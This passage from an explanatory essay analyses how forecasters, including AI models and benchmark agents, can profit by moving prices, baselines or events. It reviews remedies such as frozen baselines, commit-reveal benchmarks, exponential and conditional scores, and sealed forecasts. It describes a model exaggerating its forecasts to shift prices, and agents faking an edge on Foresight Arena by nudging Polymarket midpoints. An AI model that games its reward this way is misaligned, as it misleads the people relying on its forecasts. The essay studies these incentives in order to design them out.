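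When the label is a price, influencing the price is a form of outcome influence. The price m replaces the event's probability f, and the model can gain by moving m without changing how likely the event is. How much it can gain depends on whether the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, a choice that makes no difference when the price is fixed. Levy used both, in different experiments. The next table assumes that the price starts at 0.60 and moves a quarter of the way towards the model's report p, so that m = 0.45 + 0.25p.

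| Reward | Best report if the price stays at 0.60 | Best report if the price responds | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance from the price, −(p − m)² | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Negative cross-entropy, m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.611 |

Cross-entropy treats the price as the probability of an uncertain event, so like the log score it gives better rewards when that probability is close to 0 or 1. The model therefore exaggerates its forecast, which moves the price in the same direction. Squared distance treats the price as a known number that the model can match for a perfect score, so making the price more extreme doesn't help. But if the price fluctuates unpredictably, squared distance still rewards the model for steadying it. And a model that could trade might report 0.80, push the price to 0.80 and get a perfect score, however little information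 it had about the event.

Levy's models had no such opportunity, because the labels were recorded prices and nobody traded on the models' forecasts during training. The opportunity would arise if a developer published forecasts, waited for traders to react and then used the new prices for further training. A model that learned each new price without anticipating its own effect would settle at the fixed point, 0.60 in the example, like the forecaster who kept revising her report to match the event's latest probability. It would not drive the price to an extreme. But this depends on most traders having views of their own. If the price followed the model's forecast completely, every forecast would match its own label, and further training would teach the model nothing about the event.

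## Which remedies work for which kind of influence

A relative score, S(p, y) − S(b, y), is the forecaster's own score minus the baseline's. When a report moves the baseline, the distortion comes through the second term, so a platform can remove that term or stop b from responding to p. Neither repair changes the first term, so if the report moves the event, the forecaster's own score still rewards misreporting. The platform then has to change that score, ask a different question or keep the forecast from people who could act on it.

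### Dropping the baseline

The simplest remedy for baseline influence is to reward forecasters based on their absolute scores. In the running example, the forecaster's best report is then 0.80, whatever her weight in the crowd average. The platform loses the adjustment for question difficulty, but a closed tournament doesn't need it if everyone has to answer the same questions.

Absolute scores also reward copying. When Metaculus announced its Baseline score, which compares forecasts with a constant 50%, a reader asked whether people could collect endless points by repeating the community's average on every question. The answer was that copying would indeed earn a high score. If an event is 80% likely and the crowd forecasts 60%, a copier earns about +15 points on average, and a forecaster who knows the true probability earns about +28. A score relative to the crowd's forecast would give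 the copier zero points.

A forecaster's payoff may still depend on the baseline after it is removed from the scoring formula. If a prize goes to whoever has the best absolute score, she gains when her rivals do badly, so she still has a reason to withhold what she knows.

### Recording the baseline first

A platform can keep the adjustment for difficulty by recording the crowd's forecast before anyone sees the forecaster's report. In the example, the baseline is then 0.60 whatever she reports, and she earns the full 0.04 by reporting honestly.

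However, a recorded baseline becomes outdated. Suppose the platform records 0.60, and then news arrives that moves everyone's belief to 0.90. Someone who merely repeats the news expects a relative score of 0.09, more than twice what our forecaster earns for knowing something the crowd doesn't. The platform could record a new baseline before each update, but by then other people may have reacted to the forecaster's earlier reports.

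Recording the baseline early also doesn't remove influence that happened before then. In the Manifold experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi could still detect their price changes after 60 days, so a price recorded weeks before the forecast may already reflect someone's attempt to move it.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction during certain periods, which can also reduce baseline influence because other forecasters can't react to a number they haven't seen. How well this works depends on how much of the score comes from the hidden period.

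Suppose the platform scores our forecaster against the others' average, which starts at 0.60. When the hidden period ends, the others move a quarter of the way towards her report and then stop, and she can change her report to 0.80. If the hidden period accounts for a fifth of her score, her best opening report is 0.60. Her best opening report rises to 0.76 if the hidden period accounts for half the score, and to about 0.796 if it accounts for nine tenths. It is exactly 0.80 only if the hidden period accounts for the whole score.

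Metaculus's "spot" scores meet this last condition because they normally count only the prediction standing when the site reveals the Community Prediction. These scores give a forecaster no reason to shade her prediction to influence later baselines, but also no reason to update it after the reveal. Metaculus can separately make the period before the reveal count for half or all of a question's coverage, which measures how long a forecaster had a prediction standing. This encourages people to forecast before they can copy the Community Prediction.

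While the crowd's forecast is hidden, forecasters can't learn from one another, so one forecaster's honest report can't lead the others to correct theirs. If the platform includes her report in the average, she can still shade it towards what she expects the others to say, so the platform also needs a leave-one-out baseline.

### Secret commitments and Foresight Arena

Foresight Arena, the benchmark that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built on Polymarket questions, combines secret forecasts with a recorded price. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions. Before a deadline, an agent puts its forecasts and a secret random number through a hash function and submits the resulting code, which nobody can practically reverse. The agent later reveals the forecasts and the number, and the program checks that they produce the same code. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the forecasts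 by trying plausible lists until one matches the code.

The baseline for the Alpha Score is the Polymarket price at the commitment deadline, so it can't respond to the secret forecasts, and the agent's number has no weight in it. (If the benchmark instead averaged the revealed forecasts of four agents, secrecy would not help, and an agent in our forecaster's position would still report 0.76.)

According to the power analysis, detecting an average edge α over the market takes roughly 0.139/α² predictions. This assumes even odds, an average disagreement of 15 percentage points with the price, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 predictions, or 50 rounds, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. An honest agent that differs from the price by 15 points expects an edge of 0.0225, so the benchmark can detect an agent whose disagreements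 with the market are almost entirely justified. The published results come from a simulation in which the three best agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005, none statistically significant.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that agents "do *not* trade on the market itself", but they describe no rule or check to stop participants from trading on Polymarket before the deadline. Anyone with an Ethereum address can enter, so the organisers would struggle to match entrants to trading accounts. The push from 0.60 to 0.55 in the section on market prices would raise our forecaster's expected score by 0.0225, more than the edge the benchmark is designed to detect. An agent with no information of its own could fake an edge of 0.02 by pushing fair prices about 14 points and reporting the original prices.

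She may not need to trade. The recorded price is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. If these are 0.55 and 0.65, an offer to sell at 0.57 lowers the midpoint from 0.60 to 0.56, and she can withdraw the offer after the deadline if nobody accepts it. The benchmark makes this kind of manipulation harder by selecting markets with high trading volume, where the gap between offers is usually small and moving the midpoint costs more, but the paper doesn't measure how much harder.

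The organisers could average the price over a period whose timing participants can't predict. They could also use prices from before they announced the questions, so that nobody would know which markets to influence. But the reference agent predicts in the last ten minutes before the deadline to use the latest information. If it were scored against an older price, it would earn credit for reading public news.

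### Why these repairs don't stop outcome influence

Agents in Foresight Arena reveal their forecasts after the deadline, often while the event is still undecided. By then the baseline is fixed, but anyone who reads the forecasts can still act on them in ways that could affect the outcome.

With an outcome slope of 0.25, dropping the baseline leaves the whole incentive in place, and our forecaster reports 0.95 under the absolute score instead of the honest 0.80. Freezing the baseline changes the size of the distortion but doesn't remove it, and the forecaster reports 0.90 against a baseline recorded at 0.60. Hiding reports for a period only postpones the effect, because the final report can still influence the event once people see it.

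### A score that keeps yes-or-no reports accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed score can make the error in a yes-or-no forecast as small as one likes, provided the event's response has a known maximum slope. The trick is to shrink |G′|/G″, the ratio of stake to curvature in their bound on the error. With an exponential function, G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere. The score itself is

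e^(Kp)[1 + K(1 − p)] if the event happens, and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) if it doesn't.

In the running example, her best report becomes 0.80 + 1/(3K). With K = 25, she reports about 0.813 and the event's probability is about 0.803. The error is 0.01, compared with 0.1125 under the Brier score.

The score that gives this accuracy penalizes errors very unevenly. With K = 25, a small error lowers the expected score about 3.3 million times as much when the true probability is 0.80 as when it is 0.20. Paying a human forecaster by this score would require an impractically wide range of payments, and an AI trained on it might learn to predict well only at the high end of the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score with such a tight guarantee has a similar problem, because for a given maximum slope, the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

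As written, the score also gives the forecaster a stake in the event happening, so among several honest reports she prefers the highest. The mirrored score, G(p) = e^(−Kp), makes her prefer the lowest. In the bank-run example, with K = 25, it leads the AI to report about 0.08, which makes the chance of a run about 0.09. But to choose between the two scores, the designer has to know in advance which outcome is worse.

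Using the exponential score as a relative score can make baseline influence worse. Suppose a forecaster with a quarter of the weight in the baseline believes the probability is 0.60, while the outside crowd is at 0.80. Her best report is 0.64 under the Brier score but about 0.74 under the exponential score with K = 25, because the exponential score penalizes the baseline's error, which is at a higher probability, far more than her own.

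With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for small slopes, the smallest error a score can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the slope. For smooth scores, the reason is geometric. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and contour lines connect honest forecasts with equal expected scores. The score has to penalize errors heavily, relative to the forecaster's stake, in every direction. An exponential does this for errors that cross the contours. For an error along a contour, G's curvature equals her stake multiplied by how sharply the contour bends, so every contour would have to bend sharply. A curve that bends sharply everywhere soon closes into a tiny loop. Because G is convex, each loop would have to enclose the ones with lower scores, and tiny nested loops can't cover the triangle.

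Splitting the forecast into separate yes-or-no questions doesn't avoid this result, because the sum of their scores is itself a proper score for all three outcomes.

### Asking what would happen under each action

Another approach, proposed by Boeken and colleagues, is to make the forecast conditional on whatever connects it to the event. In their epidemic example, no single forecast is correct, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it stays correct whatever officials do.

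Conditional forecasting works if the forecast affects the event only through the condition. If a frightening forecast also made people stay at home without an official order, a forecast conditional on official policy could still change its own accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove that when the assumed causal links allow the forecast to affect the event in a way that bypasses the condition, at least one situation consistent with those links has no correct conditional forecast.

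But an ordinary score may not reward an honest conditional forecast, as the intensive care example showed. Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem affects classical proper scores in general, and they offer two repairs. (Hudson's zero-sum scoring among informed forecasters is another.)

The first remedy pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a smaller amount for accuracy. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and extra care raises a patient's chance of survival from 10% to 80%. The hospital pays the forecaster the value of the outcome plus half of one minus the squared error. An honest forecaster expects 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22. If she lies so that the hospital withholds the extra care, she expects 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.56. The accuracy payment is at most 0.5, so it cannot make up for the 0.70 lost through a bad decision, but it still rewards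 her for honestly forecasting the outcome of the action the hospital takes.

The hospital has to know the minimum difference in value between its options. If two options might be almost equally good, the accuracy payment has to be tiny. False forecasts about rejected actions also don't lower the score unless they change the decision.

The second repair scores only accuracy, removing the reward for making events predictable. It needs at least two outcomes for each action that the decision-maker takes. For two independent events with the same probability f(p) after the report, the penalty that Boeken and colleagues derive simplifies to

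(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

the product of the two errors. Its expected value is exactly (p − f(p))². In the running example, a report of 0.95 has an expected penalty of 0.0127 and the honest 0.80 has none. A hospital with many similar patients could use this method, but nobody can observe the same election twice. In the bank-run example, all three honest reports would have an expected penalty of zero, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a run but no reason to prevent one either.

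Boeken and colleagues also discuss an older method in which the decision-maker chooses partly at random and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen action. Her expected score then gives every action equal weight, so she gains nothing by steering the decision. However, the hospital would occasionally have to withhold care it believed would save a patient.

### Fixed pay and an audit

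An audit added to a proper score can't eliminate misreporting, so Chan proposes replacing the score with a fixed payment and keeping the audit. The forecaster then has no stake in the event or the baseline, and only reporting q minimises her expected penalty. Without a competing incentive, even a small penalty is enough in theory to make her report q.

To set the penalty, the auditor needs some evidence of q, the event's probability before the forecaster reports. Chan suggests that investigators could subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported a figure. But a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and an auditor who already knew q wouldn't need the forecast. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way. Even a perfect audit would make the forecaster report q, which is accurate only if publishing it leaves the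 event's probability at q.

### Keeping the forecast from people who could act on it

A forecast can't influence the baseline or the event if the baseline excludes it and nobody who could change either one sees it until the event is over. The forecaster also must not influence either one by trading or spreading information. Keeping the forecast secret works for testing forecasting skill, but it prevents anyone from using the forecast to make decisions in the meantime.

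A short horizon can have a similar effect. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 forecasting project that predicted only the near future, because policy changes would take longer to affect the numbers. The public could see these forecasts, but they were less useful for deciding policy.

A platform could also decide at random, after each report, whether to publish it or seal it until the event is over, and score only the sealed reports. The forecaster would then get the best expected score by reporting how likely the event would be if nobody read her forecast. A forecast that a patient has a 90% risk of death without treatment would be useful to a doctor, even though it would no longer be accurate once the doctor acted on it. Oesterheld and colleagues mention related proposals, in which an AI predicts a world that it can't influence.

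The table assumes that scores without a baseline determine the forecaster's whole payoff.

| Remedy | If the report moves the baseline | If the report moves the event | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute proper score | Removes the incentive | Leaves it: best report 0.95 in the example | No adjustment for difficulty; rewards copying |
| Baseline recorded before the forecast | Removes it, apart from earlier influence | Leaves it: best report 0.90 against 0.60 | The baseline goes stale |
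| Leave-one-out baseline | Removes only the weight of her own number | Leaves it | Others can still react to her |
| Hidden crowd forecast | Removes others' reactions while hidden | Postpones it | The crowd learns less |
| Secret commitment, market price at the deadline | Removes it, apart from trades on the side | Leaves it once forecasts are public | Others can't learn from the forecast before the deadline |
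| Exponential score without a baseline | Removes it | Makes the error small for yes-or-no events | Very uneven stakes; needs a limit on the slope |
| Conditional forecasts with an ordinary relative score | Leaves it | Makes honesty possible but may not reward it | The condition must capture the forecast's whole effect |
| Conditional forecasts, paid by results plus accuracy | Removes it | Rewards honesty about the chosen action | Needs known values and a clear gap between options |
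| Accuracy measured on repeated outcomes | Removes it | Removes it, if an honest report exists | Needs several comparable events |
| Zero-sum scores among informed forecasters | Removes it only if rivals don't react | Rewards honesty about the chosen action | All forecasters must know the true probabilities |
| Fixed pay with an audit | Removes it | Rewards reporting q | The auditor needs evidence of q |
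| Forecast sealed until the event is over | Removes it, if the baseline excludes her | Removes it | Useless for decisions in the meantime |
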